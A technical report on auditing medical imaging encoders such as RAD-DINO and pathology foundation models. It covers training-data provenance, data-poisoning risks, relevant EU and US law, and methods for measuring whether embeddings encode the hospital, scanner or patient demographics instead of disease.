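The information an encoder keeps depends on its training images and how the developer processed them, so an auditor first identifies both. The auditor lists every dataset, every filter that removed items from a dataset, the base model whose weights training started from, any adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model) and any prompt. For each entry, the auditor records who could have changed it and the evidence for this.

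Prompts matter only if the model takes text as input. With a CLIP-type encoder, a developer can compare each X-ray with two written phrases, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", instead of using a classifier. Anyone who can edit the phrases can then change the output without changing the model's weights.

### What counts as evidence

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 checksum has 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different code. If the auditor's copy yields the same checksum the publisher posted, the two files are identical for all practical purposes. But an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often also replace the checksum posted beside it, so careful publishers add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

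A checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was computed. If a technician altered a film in 2019 and the curators computed their checksums in 2020, every checksum will still match. A signature shows only who released the weights, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that some of its training data were bad. To trace what happened before the files were checksummed or signed, the auditor needs data records, which document the scanner that made each film, the person or program that exported it, and the rule for keeping or dropping it.

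### A ledger for the pneumothorax flag

The hospital's system from the first section has a fairly short list because it adds only a linear classifier to RAD-DINO. But Microsoft started training RAD-DINO from DINOv2, an encoder that Meta had trained on about 142 million images, largely from the web.

| Entry | Who could have changed it | Evidence to ask for | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 starting weights | Meta; whoever controlled the download | Checksum matching Meta's release | The images behind them, which Meta did not publish with the weights |
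| 882,775 chest films | Staff at the source hospitals; curators of the five collections; Microsoft | List of files, with a checksum for each | Changes made before the curators received the films |
| Filters and training code | Microsoft | Code version, settings, log of excluded films | Whether this code really produced these weights |
| Choice of checkpoint | Microsoft; whoever labelled the validation films | Scores of all the candidates | How a different validation set would have changed the choice |
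| Adapter or fine-tuning | Nobody, if the hospital uses the public file | Checksum of the file in use | Nothing, if it matches |
| 1,500 labelled films | Radiographers, radiologists, archive and research staff | Export log, names of readers, checksums | Changes made before the export |
| Classifier and alarm threshold | The hospital's developers | A repeat of the training | Very little |

An auditor can check only the last row from start to finish. If the developers used the usual penalty on large weights, exactly one set of 769 numbers minimises the loss, so retraining on the same 1,500 embeddings should give the same classifier apart from rounding. The encoder can't be checked this way, because random batches and small differences between processors mean that even Microsoft, repeating its own run, would almost certainly end up with a different file. An auditor therefore has only Microsoft's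 word and logs as evidence that the published weights came from the 882,775 films.

Even the number of films is uncertain, since the two published counts differ by roughly 49,000. The difference could come from filtering, a mix-up between versions or a simple error. An auditor can find the number by counting the entries in the published file list, but this would not verify the images, because a file can keep its name when its pixels change.

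A mismatched checksum is also informative. For example, MAIRA-X's further-trained copy of RAD-DINO can't match the public checksum. An auditor who sees the mismatch knows to ask for a second set of data records, but can't tell from the checksum what the extra training did.

### Why unlabelled data are harder to trace

Looking at each of RAD-DINO's training films for ten seconds would take about 2,450 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At the same pace, the hospital's 1,500 labelled films would take a little over four hours. No one could read all of Comet's 115 billion medical events.

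Labelling images requires someone to look at them, and self-supervised learning removes that requirement. PadChest, which contains the stray skull image, is one of the five datasets used to train RAD-DINO. Filtering may have removed the skull image, or the model may have been trained on it. An auditor who had the file name could check the list of training images.

Labels also offer something to check against. A second radiologist who disagrees with a label draws attention to the film, but an unlabelled film has no label to dispute. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) that existing quality monitoring detects wrong labels and technical failures but misses deliberate manipulation. For unlabelled films, such monitoring can detect only the technical failures.

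Collection is mostly automatic. Scanners send images to the hospital's archive, and a program exports them. Programs at other hospitals do the same, and the exports are combined into one collection. Many people in ordinary jobs have access to the data along the way. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. Any of them could alter the training data without seeing the training code.

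The model's training also started from the weights of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. Even an auditor who could verify all 882,775 films would learn nothing about those images. Further training doesn't necessarily erase their influence, and Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which backdoors planted during self-supervised learning survived later fine-tuning.

### When the data never leave the hospital

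Federated training makes the ledger harder still. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the resulting weights, or the change in them, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them and sends the result back for another round. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ films out of a total of $n$ and returns weights $w_k$, the new shared model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

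If 50 hospitals have 20,000 films each, every hospital contributes one fiftieth of the change to the shared model. A dishonest hospital can get around this limit by sending a change 50 times as large as the shift it wants.

Coordinators can respond with Byzantine-robust aggregation, a family of averaging rules designed to tolerate some dishonest participants. One simple version takes the median. If four honest hospitals return 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12 for a particular weight and a fifth returns 5.00, the mean rises from 0.10 to 1.08, but the median rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The fifth hospital could have shifted the median just as far by returning 0.115, which is within the honest range. Honest hospitals return different values because their patients and scanners differ, and an attacker can hide within that variation round after round. Honest training may pull the weight back, so the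 shifts don't simply add up. Still, Abtahi and colleagues report that published attacks have defeated these rules by staying within the normal range.

They call federated training a risk amplifier, which seems right for attribution. If a pooled collection turns out to contain altered films, someone can open the files and see which hospital sent them. The coordinator of a federated project doesn't have the files, and some privacy protocols also hide each hospital's individual update. The claim is weaker for keeping bad data out, since pooled collections can also take in altered films from one hospital and, judging by the arithmetic above, nobody looks at most of the films in them.

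An auditor can ask for two things before training starts, and neither requires films to leave the hospitals. Each hospital can list its files with their checksums and send the coordinator one checksum of the list. This commits the hospital to a fixed dataset without identifying any patient, but it can't show whether films were altered earlier. If the protocol allows, the coordinator can also keep every hospital's update from every round, so that investigators can later rebuild the model without a suspect hospital's contributions. The rebuilt model is only approximate, because the other hospitals computed their later updates from a model that already included the suspect ones.

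### Eight scenarios and no incidents

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. In most of them, the attacker is an insider with the access their job provides.

| Target | Supposed attacker | Estimated time to detection | The researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
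| Language model for clinical decisions | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Federated pathology classifier | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
| Records written by AI scribes | Group staging fake patient visits | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
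| Triage in a crisis | Insider with access to old crisis records | Over a year | Low |
| Vendor's foundation model | State, vendor insider or competitor | Over a year | Medium |

These are projections. Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are not documented incidents, that the team attacked no production system, and that the detection times come from expert judgement. The estimated detection time is 6–12 months in the abstract but "often 12-24+ months" in the conclusion. The researchers rated no scenario as high confidence, a rating they reserved for direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

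The choice of studies also limits the conclusions. The team prioritized papers that reported reproducible attacks with figures for their success. These papers can show that poisoning works in a laboratory, but not how often it fails, because failed attempts are rarely published. Much of the evidence on images comes from CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs. The team's precedent for the vendor scenario is SolarWinds, in which intruders tampered with a company's ordinary software, not an AI model, before it reached thousands of customers.

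The paper is poor evidence of how likely an attack is. It reports no real cases, but that is poor evidence that none has occurred, since a successful attack would be hard to notice. The paper is more useful for filling in the "who could have changed it" column. In its hypothetical vendor scenario, which is the most relevant to encoders, a single poisoned foundation model reaches 50 to 200 institutions, each of which sees only its own share of the errors. The paper also argues that a hospital isn't safe just because it builds its own model. Hospital staff can alter the data just as easily, and the hospital probably starts from somebody else's weights.

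### Does privacy law protect the attacker?

The deception in the fake-visit scenario is hard to detect because each visit really takes place and the record describes it accurately. The deception becomes visible only when someone compares many patients, and US and EU privacy laws (HIPAA and the GDPR) restrict that kind of comparison.

It is less clear how much the privacy laws restrict detection. In the preprint of *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) wrote that regulations "prevent" the pattern analysis detection needs. In the journal version, they acknowledge that both laws allow processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security interests, and they describe the obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to set up a formal monitoring procedure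 and document its reasons. They say most institutions avoid large searches across identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. This is the researchers' own reading of the law, and they did not measure how much delay privacy rules cause.

An auditor can often work inside the hospital, for a documented security purpose, and take only checksums and counts off site.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also helps auditors a little by widening the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. That basis previously covered providers of high-risk systems, and now extends to the organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. The permission is exceptional, applies only where strictly necessary, and does not mention poisoning. But a poisoned model that misses disease in one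 ethnic group would look biased, so a lawful bias check could find the harm even if it couldn't identify the cause.

### European law

The AI Act covers most of the record of where a model's training data and weights came from. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to have data management practices that cover the origin and collection of their training data, and to examine the data for bias. Article 11 requires technical documentation that describes the origin of the datasets and any use of third parties' pre-trained systems. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

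These duties are binding but don't yet apply to medical devices. An AI system in this field counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require third-party assessment. The duties for such products were due to apply by August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

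The delay is related to missing technical standards. Article 15 sets no thresholds, so developers need a standard to judge how much protection against poisoning is enough, and those who follow an official standard are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

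The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where the device regulations already give equal protection. Some of the duties above could therefore apply to medical devices in a reduced form.

The AI Act addresses poisoning, but Article 15 prescribes no particular test. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore right, in a narrow sense, that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing.

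### American law

In the United States, most of the relevant texts are recommendations. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) says that "should" in the agency's guidance means suggested or recommended, and that guidance creates no enforceable duty unless it cites a statute or regulation.

Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have had to follow a revised quality management regulation whose requirements include risk management. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet, to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. They must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Failure to comply with this section is a prohibited act, according to MedDeviceGuide, a website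 for manufacturers.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is the document closest to an auditor's questions. It lists data poisoning and inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to AI devices, according to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports that the FDA asks manufacturers in the draft to explain any pre-trained models they used, including the training datasets and how they obtained the models. The agency wants to finalise the guidance during the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, but even the final version will only be a recommendation.

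The FDA has already issued final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A predetermined change control plan describes how the manufacturer will modify an AI device and assess each modification. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Yearly retraining of the pneumothorax classifier would fit easily into such a plan. A new release of RAD-DINO is harder to plan for, because Microsoft decides its timing and contents. The manufacturer can keep control by recording the checksum of the version it tested and treating any other file as a change.

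| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Bearing on data and weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10, 11 and 15 | Binding, but for medical devices only from August 2028 | Data origin, documentation, measures against poisoning and altered inputs |
| Section 524B | Binding for cyber devices | List of software components |
| FDA quality management regulation | Binding | Risk management |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation, final | Security of the device and its third-party software |
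| FDA guidance on planned changes | Recommendation, final | Retraining and replacement of models |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommendation, draft | Poisoning; source and data of pre-trained models |

### One encoder in many devices

The American and European texts both touch on borrowed encoders, but through the device manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a provider to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. Many medical encoders come from such releases. The American draft, as DLA Piper points out, doesn't explicitly address open-source or third-party models, although its request for the history of pre-trained models would cover them.

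If thirty manufacturers build on the same encoder, each may describe it differently in its own file. These duties don't require anyone to compare the descriptions, so a hospital that finds a flaw in one product has no sure way to learn which other products share it.

The software bill of materials could help, since it is meant to let people find every product that contains a faulty component. It is uncertain whether a file of weights counts as a software component under Section 524B, but a hospital can still require in its purchase contracts that the bill list the encoder by name, version and checksum.

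## Measuring whether the representation encodes disease or the hospital

To learn what a trained encoder kept from its images, an auditor runs labelled images through it and measures how strongly the embeddings reflect the diagnosis and how strongly they reflect the hospital. Even complete training records can't show this. Most published measurements come from pathology, where public collections record which hospital supplied each slide. Some hospitals' slides are easy to tell apart by eye. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that in Camelyon, a Dutch collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, tissue from Utrecht looks markedly more purple than tissue from Radboud University Medical Center.

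### Assembling a balanced sample

The auditor needs equal numbers of images for every combination of diagnosis and hospital. Suppose hospitals A and B supply the same number of slides, and 90% of A's slides but only 10% of B's show a tumour. A classifier that detects only tumours could then identify the right hospital for 90% of the slides, and the auditor would mistake tumour detection for a hospital signature. In a balanced sample, the same classifier would be right half the time.

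Balancing quickly reduces the amount of usable data. In the PadChest training split described earlier, one scanner maker has only 29 films with pneumothorax, so a balanced set for two makers and two diagnoses can hold at most 116 films. The hospital with the pneumothorax flag can't look for a hospital signature using only its own films, because they all come from one place. It can compare its scanners, or add public films from other hospitals.

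Hospitals with equal shares of each diagnosis can still differ in their patients' age or stage of disease, and a classifier could use those differences to tell the hospitals apart. Scanning the same slides on two machines rules this out, but it measures only the scanner's contribution to the hospital signature.

### Probing for the diagnosis and the hospital

Next, the auditor passes every image through the frozen encoder and saves the embeddings. The auditor then trains one linear probe to predict the diagnosis from the embeddings and another to predict the hospital. Each patient's images must all go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a probe can score well by recognising the patient's slide.

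De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran this comparison on ten public pathology encoders. They used 2,000 small image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five hospitals or tissue suppliers, with 100 patches from each of the 20 combinations that existed. The probes predicted the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 25% on either task.

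The gap between the two results makes the encoders look somewhat worse than they are, because every patch shows its laboratory's stain but some patches may contain too little information to identify the tissue.

Of the encoders, Phikon-v2 and Phikon had the highest accuracy for both cancer type and hospital. De Jong and colleagues ask whether such encoders recognise cancer types partly through hospital features. Another possible explanation is that both encoders' training data include TCGA, and so may include the test slides.

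### Present in the embedding, or used by the classifier

A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the hospital's identity, but not that a downstream model uses it. Suppose the embeddings of hospital B's slides equal those of hospital A's plus a constant shift $s$. A hospital probe succeeds whenever the shift is large compared with the ordinary scatter among slides. A downstream model with weights $w$ scores B's slides higher by $w \cdot s$, which can be zero even when the shift is large.

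Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first tracking disease and the second tracking the hospital, and let $s = (0, 2)$. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ ignores the hospital, while one with weights $(1, 0.5)$ adds 1 to the score of every slide from hospital B. Putting weight on the second number lowers the training loss if most of the tumours in the training set come from B, but not if tumours are equally common at both hospitals.

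For a linear downstream model such as the pneumothorax flag, the auditor can calculate $w \cdot s$. They average the embeddings of healthy films from each of two scanners, subtract one average from the other to get $s$, and take the dot product of $s$ with the flag's 768 weights, $w$. A result of 0.7 would mean the change of scanner alone doubles the odds the flag assigns to pneumothorax, provided the two groups of healthy patients are alike.

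Experiments confirm that a representation can encode the hospital without a classifier relying on that information. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found stronger hospital signatures in newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow than in older ones such as Ciga. Yet tumour classifiers built on the newer encoders were slightly more accurate and more stable when hospital and diagnosis partly coincided in the training data.

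If a linear probe fails to identify the hospital, that is weak evidence that the representation doesn't encode it, because a nonlinear classifier might still recover it. Auditors who want to claim that the representation carries no hospital signature should also try a small neural network as the probe.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

Some uses of an encoder, such as clustering and image retrieval, depend on the distances between embeddings. For these the auditor looks at each image's nearest neighbours and counts how many share its diagnosis and how many share its hospital. De Jong and colleagues call the ratio of the two counts the robustness index. Let $p$ be the share of neighbours, over all images, that have the same diagnosis as the image they surround, and $q$ the share that come from the same hospital. Then

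$$R = \frac{p}{q}.$$

The researchers used the 50 nearest neighbours of each image. A value above 1 means an image's neighbours share its diagnosis more often than its hospital.

The trouble with a plain ratio is that its neutral value depends on the test set. With two diagnoses and five hospitals, a completely random arrangement would give 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which looks like an excellent score. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a normalised version that compares each share with chance. If $D$ is the number of diagnoses and $H$ the number of hospitals, then

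$$I = \frac{p - 1/D}{1/D} - \frac{q - 1/H}{1/H} = Dp - Hq.$$

Suppose there are two diagnoses and two hospitals, and that 60% of neighbours share the diagnosis and 80% share the hospital. Chance agreement is 50% for both, so the first term is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and the second is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The index is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the hospital shapes this neighbourhood more than the disease does.

Witte and colleagues state that the index always lies between −1 and 1, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Both shares can run from 0 to 1, so $Dp - Hq$ can run from $-H$ to $D$, or from −2 to 2 in the example. The index could reach 2 if an auditor scans every slide on two machines and looks at one neighbour per image. The nearest neighbour of each image may well be the other scan of the same slide, in which case every neighbour shares the diagnosis and none shares the scanner.

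With two diagnoses and two hospitals, the stated limits hold as long as neither share falls below chance. With more groups, they fail even in ordinary cases. For example, an encoder that grouped five diagnoses perfectly and ignored the hospital would score 4. A score of 0.8 is therefore close to the best plausible result on one test set and mediocre on another. Dividing the first term by $D - 1$ and the second by $H - 1$ would make each term equal 1 for perfect grouping, whatever the number of groups.

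The formula also assumes groups of equal size. If 90% of the images are from healthy patients, 82% of randomly chosen pairs share a diagnosis, so the first term is 0.64 even for an encoder whose output carries no information about the images.

### PathoROB's version

PathoROB, a public benchmark for pathology encoders, uses a different formula under the same name. It leaves out neighbours that share both diagnosis and hospital, or neither, because their closeness could have either cause. Of the rest, it counts those with the same diagnosis from another hospital ($SO$) and those with another diagnosis from the same hospital ($OS$):

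$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}.$$

In the worked example, suppose that sharing a diagnosis and sharing a hospital are independent. Then 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of neighbours belong to $SO$ and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% to $OS$, so the index is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. The three formulas give quite different values for the same embeddings, so an auditor who reads "robustness index" in a developer's report has to check which formula the developer used.

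| Version | Score in the example | Disease and hospital equal | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (de Jong and colleagues) | 0.75 | 1, if chance is equal for both | 0 upwards |
| Normalised (Witte and colleagues) | −0.4 | 0 | −2 to 2 here |
| PathoROB | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

### Scores for ten encoders, then twenty

In the test set that de Jong and colleagues used, a random pair of patches has a 21% chance of sharing the cancer type and the same chance of sharing the hospital. A score of 1 is therefore a fair dividing line between encoding mainly the cancer type and encoding mainly the hospital. Only one of the ten encoders scored above 1.

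| Encoder | Cancer type, probe accuracy | Hospital, probe accuracy | Robustness index (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Virchow | 72.7% | 93.2% | 0.93 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 1.2 |

The auditor needs both kinds of measurement because two models can match on one and differ on the other. Probes identify the hospital equally well from UNI and Virchow2, but the hospital has much less influence on which patches lie close together in Virchow2 than in UNI.

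The researchers also classified each patch by a vote among its neighbours and, when the result was wrong, checked which hospitals the neighbours that voted for it came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own hospital, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the hospital had no influence.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) introduced the PathoROB benchmark and used it to test 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. Probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, and all 20 encoders had robustness deficits. Larger encoders with more varied training data did best, as did those trained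 on images and text together.

Clustering without labels also groups patches more by hospital than by disease. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon patches with a standard method. They compared the clusters with the known groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.46 for the hospital and 0.00 for whether the tissue contained cancer. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while patches from the two hospitals with other scanners formed separate clouds. Much of the difference between hospitals therefore probably comes from their scanners.

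### Who wrote the test

The benchmark's makers have ties to companies that develop pathology encoders. De Jong did the 2025 study after leaving one such company, Kaiko, and before joining another, Aignostics. Aignostics researchers helped build PathoROB. In January 2026, between PathoROB's preprint and its journal publication, the company released an encoder, Atlas 2, in collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. *Atlas 2* (2026) uses PathoROB to rank the company's models as the most robust, but Aignostics knew early on what the benchmark rewards because its researchers helped build it.

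The data and code are public, however, and other groups have obtained similar scores. On the Camelyon part, Grisi and colleagues at Radboud report 0.806 for Virchow2 and 0.019 for Phikon-v2, and Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv report 0.799 and 0.019. The general finding doesn't depend on PathoROB either. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, tested pathology encoders on three separate datasets. Performance dropped on outside data, and the features often encoded which dataset an image came from.

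The formula can base each encoder's score on a different and fairly small part of the data. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches contribute to the score, depending on the encoder. The benchmark uses each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, and for most patches all 11 share its diagnosis and hospital. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149.

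Their alternative searches outwards from every patch until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. If $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ are the average distances to them, the patch's margin is

$$m = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

With distances of 0.30 and 0.20, for example, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so disease matters more than the hospital around that patch. Virchow2 tied for the best median margin, yet 12.9% of its patches had a margin of zero or less, as did 99.3% of patches for the encoder Hibou-L. Classifying patches by their neighbours in Hibou-L's representation still identified tumours with 97.1% accuracy, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

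### When hospital and diagnosis coincide in the training data

The hospital can predict the diagnosis in training data, as it did in the COVID-19 X-ray collection described earlier. To find out whether a signature does harm, researchers train downstream models on data in which this link is made progressively stronger. In 2024, Kömen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 30,000 Camelyon patches. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. In the most extreme version, all tumour patches came from one hospital and all normal patches from the other. The test patches had the opposite pattern.

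Tumour accuracy fell from over 90% to between 20% and 50%, depending on the encoder. In the most extreme version, the training labels fit "tumour" and "hospital" equally well, so no method could have determined from them which was the intended target. The less extreme versions are more informative. Accuracy had already dropped considerably when 83% of one hospital's patches and 17% of the other's showed tumours, an imbalance that could easily occur in real collections. BIFOLD describes a case from the PathoROB study in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

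The effect also appears in models that classify whole slides by combining thousands of patches. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested six encoders on four slide collections and found that accuracy fell as hospital and diagnosis became more closely linked in the training data. Their test slides had no such link, so a model that relied only on the hospital would score at chance instead of below it.

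Measurements on the frozen encoder predict this damage fairly well. Across 20 encoders, Grisi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 on Camelyon between an encoder's median margin and how robust its classifiers were. The correlation was lower, at 0.64, on patches from hospitals absent from the training data, because an unfamiliar hospital also causes other difficulties.

### Recolouring the slides or correcting the embeddings

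The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, in which software shifts each slide's colours towards a shared standard. After Kömen and colleagues applied two common methods in 2024, probes still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on Camelyon and over 80% on a set of lung cancer slides for most encoders. Tumour classification accuracy improved on the lopsided training sets, but stayed below chance on the most lopsided set.

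In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that normalisation helped when hospital and diagnosis coincided in training. When they trained a classifier on some institutions and tested it on another, without such a link, normalisation brought marginal gains or slight losses. Normalisation may also alter more than colour. *SemaNorm* (2026) measured shifts in the embeddings after conventional normalisation, even for encoders that are robust to staining.

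Batch correction works on the embeddings instead. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from gene-expression research. In simplified form, it takes each number in the embedding, subtracts the hospital's average $m_h$, divides by the hospital's spread $s_h$, and restores the overall average $m$ and spread $s$:

$$z' = \frac{z - m_h}{s_h}\, s + m.$$

Subtracting each hospital's average embedding can remove information about disease along with information about the hospital. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for tumours and 0 for healthy tissue, and that 90% of hospital A's slides and 10% of hospital B's show tumours. The averages are 0.9 and 0.1. After subtraction, a tumour slide from A has the value 0.1 and a healthy slide from B has −0.1, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. The full method can preserve information about the diagnosis if the user supplies it, but the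 effects of disease and hospital cannot be separated when each hospital has only one diagnosis.

Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat in 48 combinations of encoder, slide collection and method of combining patches. Accuracy, averaged over all degrees of link between hospital and diagnosis, fell in 34 combinations and rose in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. ComBat often raised this average on Camelyon, by up to 7.8 points, but nearly always lowered it on a set of breast cancer slides, by up to 8.5. The PathoROB paper is more positive about such corrections, which considerably reduced the risk of errors in its tests but did not eliminate it. Because results vary so much by collection, a hospital would have to test a correction on its own task before relying on it.

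Fine-tuning the encoder itself has given larger gains. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. For Phikon-v2, agreement between clusters and hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement between clusters and the presence of cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67, although none of those hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning. Average performance on medical tasks also rose. The researchers were testing their own company's method, and it did not always work as well. The original Phikon still scored only 0.24 on Camelyon after fine-tuning.

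### Sex, age and race

The same probes can test whether a representation encodes a patient's sex, age or race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) drew wide attention to the subject by showing that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which clinicians cannot do. Foundation models encode such attributes too. For example, sex can be predicted almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings.

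A model that encodes a trait strongly does not necessarily make unequal errors across groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of a chest X-ray network and predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. But the gap in diagnostic performance between groups, measured on a score that combines precision and recall, was smallest for sex (1.6), larger for age (4.1) and largest for race (8.7).

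*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine frozen encoders, including RAD-DINO, and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUROC. But at a shared alarm threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 films without the finding.

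Both results can be true because AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients within a group. Suppose healthy patients in one group have scores spread around 0 and sick patients around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The classifier catches 84% of the sick and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy. In a second group every score is 0.5 higher. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups, but in the second the classifier catches 93% of the sick and wrongly flags 31% of the healthy.

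The pattern also appeared with an untrained encoder whose weights were random, so these gaps can arise without anything an encoder learns in training. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining anything, but they did not test a remedy, and a threshold that depends on race raises ethical and legal questions. They also found no differences in AUROC, but this is weaker evidence that none exist for small groups, such as the 552 Hispanic patients in the test data. The published list of RAD-DINO's training images includes 114,625 of the 125,992 chest films used for testing, so the researchers repeated part of their analysis without RAD-DINO.

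### Does removing a trait cost accuracy?

The usual objection to removing such traits from embeddings is that some matter medically. Hearts, for example, change with age and differ between the sexes. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that its models predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions as well. Predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly, and they seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. An auditor can therefore defend keeping age more easily than keeping race, but should test either choice.

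Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age from chest X-ray embeddings using LEACE, a formula that alters embeddings just enough that no linear classifier can recover a chosen trait. Erasure reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model calls sick patients healthy. It did not make it harder for outsiders to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular patient was in its training data. That risk depended more on the downstream model. On RAD-DINO embeddings, an attacker reached an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network, though the two models had almost the same diagnostic performance.

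If linear erasure leaves no linear classifier able to tell age groups apart, the groups must have the same average embedding, so a linear downstream model gives them the same average score. Where older patients have more disease, erasure removes a difference in scores that was partly correct.

To test how much erasing the trait harms performance, the auditor fits the eraser on training patients only and confirms with linear and nonlinear probes that the trait is gone from the test embeddings. They then train the downstream model once on the original embeddings and once on the erased embeddings of the same patients, and compare AUROC, sensitivity and false alarms in every group. As a control, they erase the same number of random directions. Removing a few random directions from an embedding of 768 numbers should barely affect performance.

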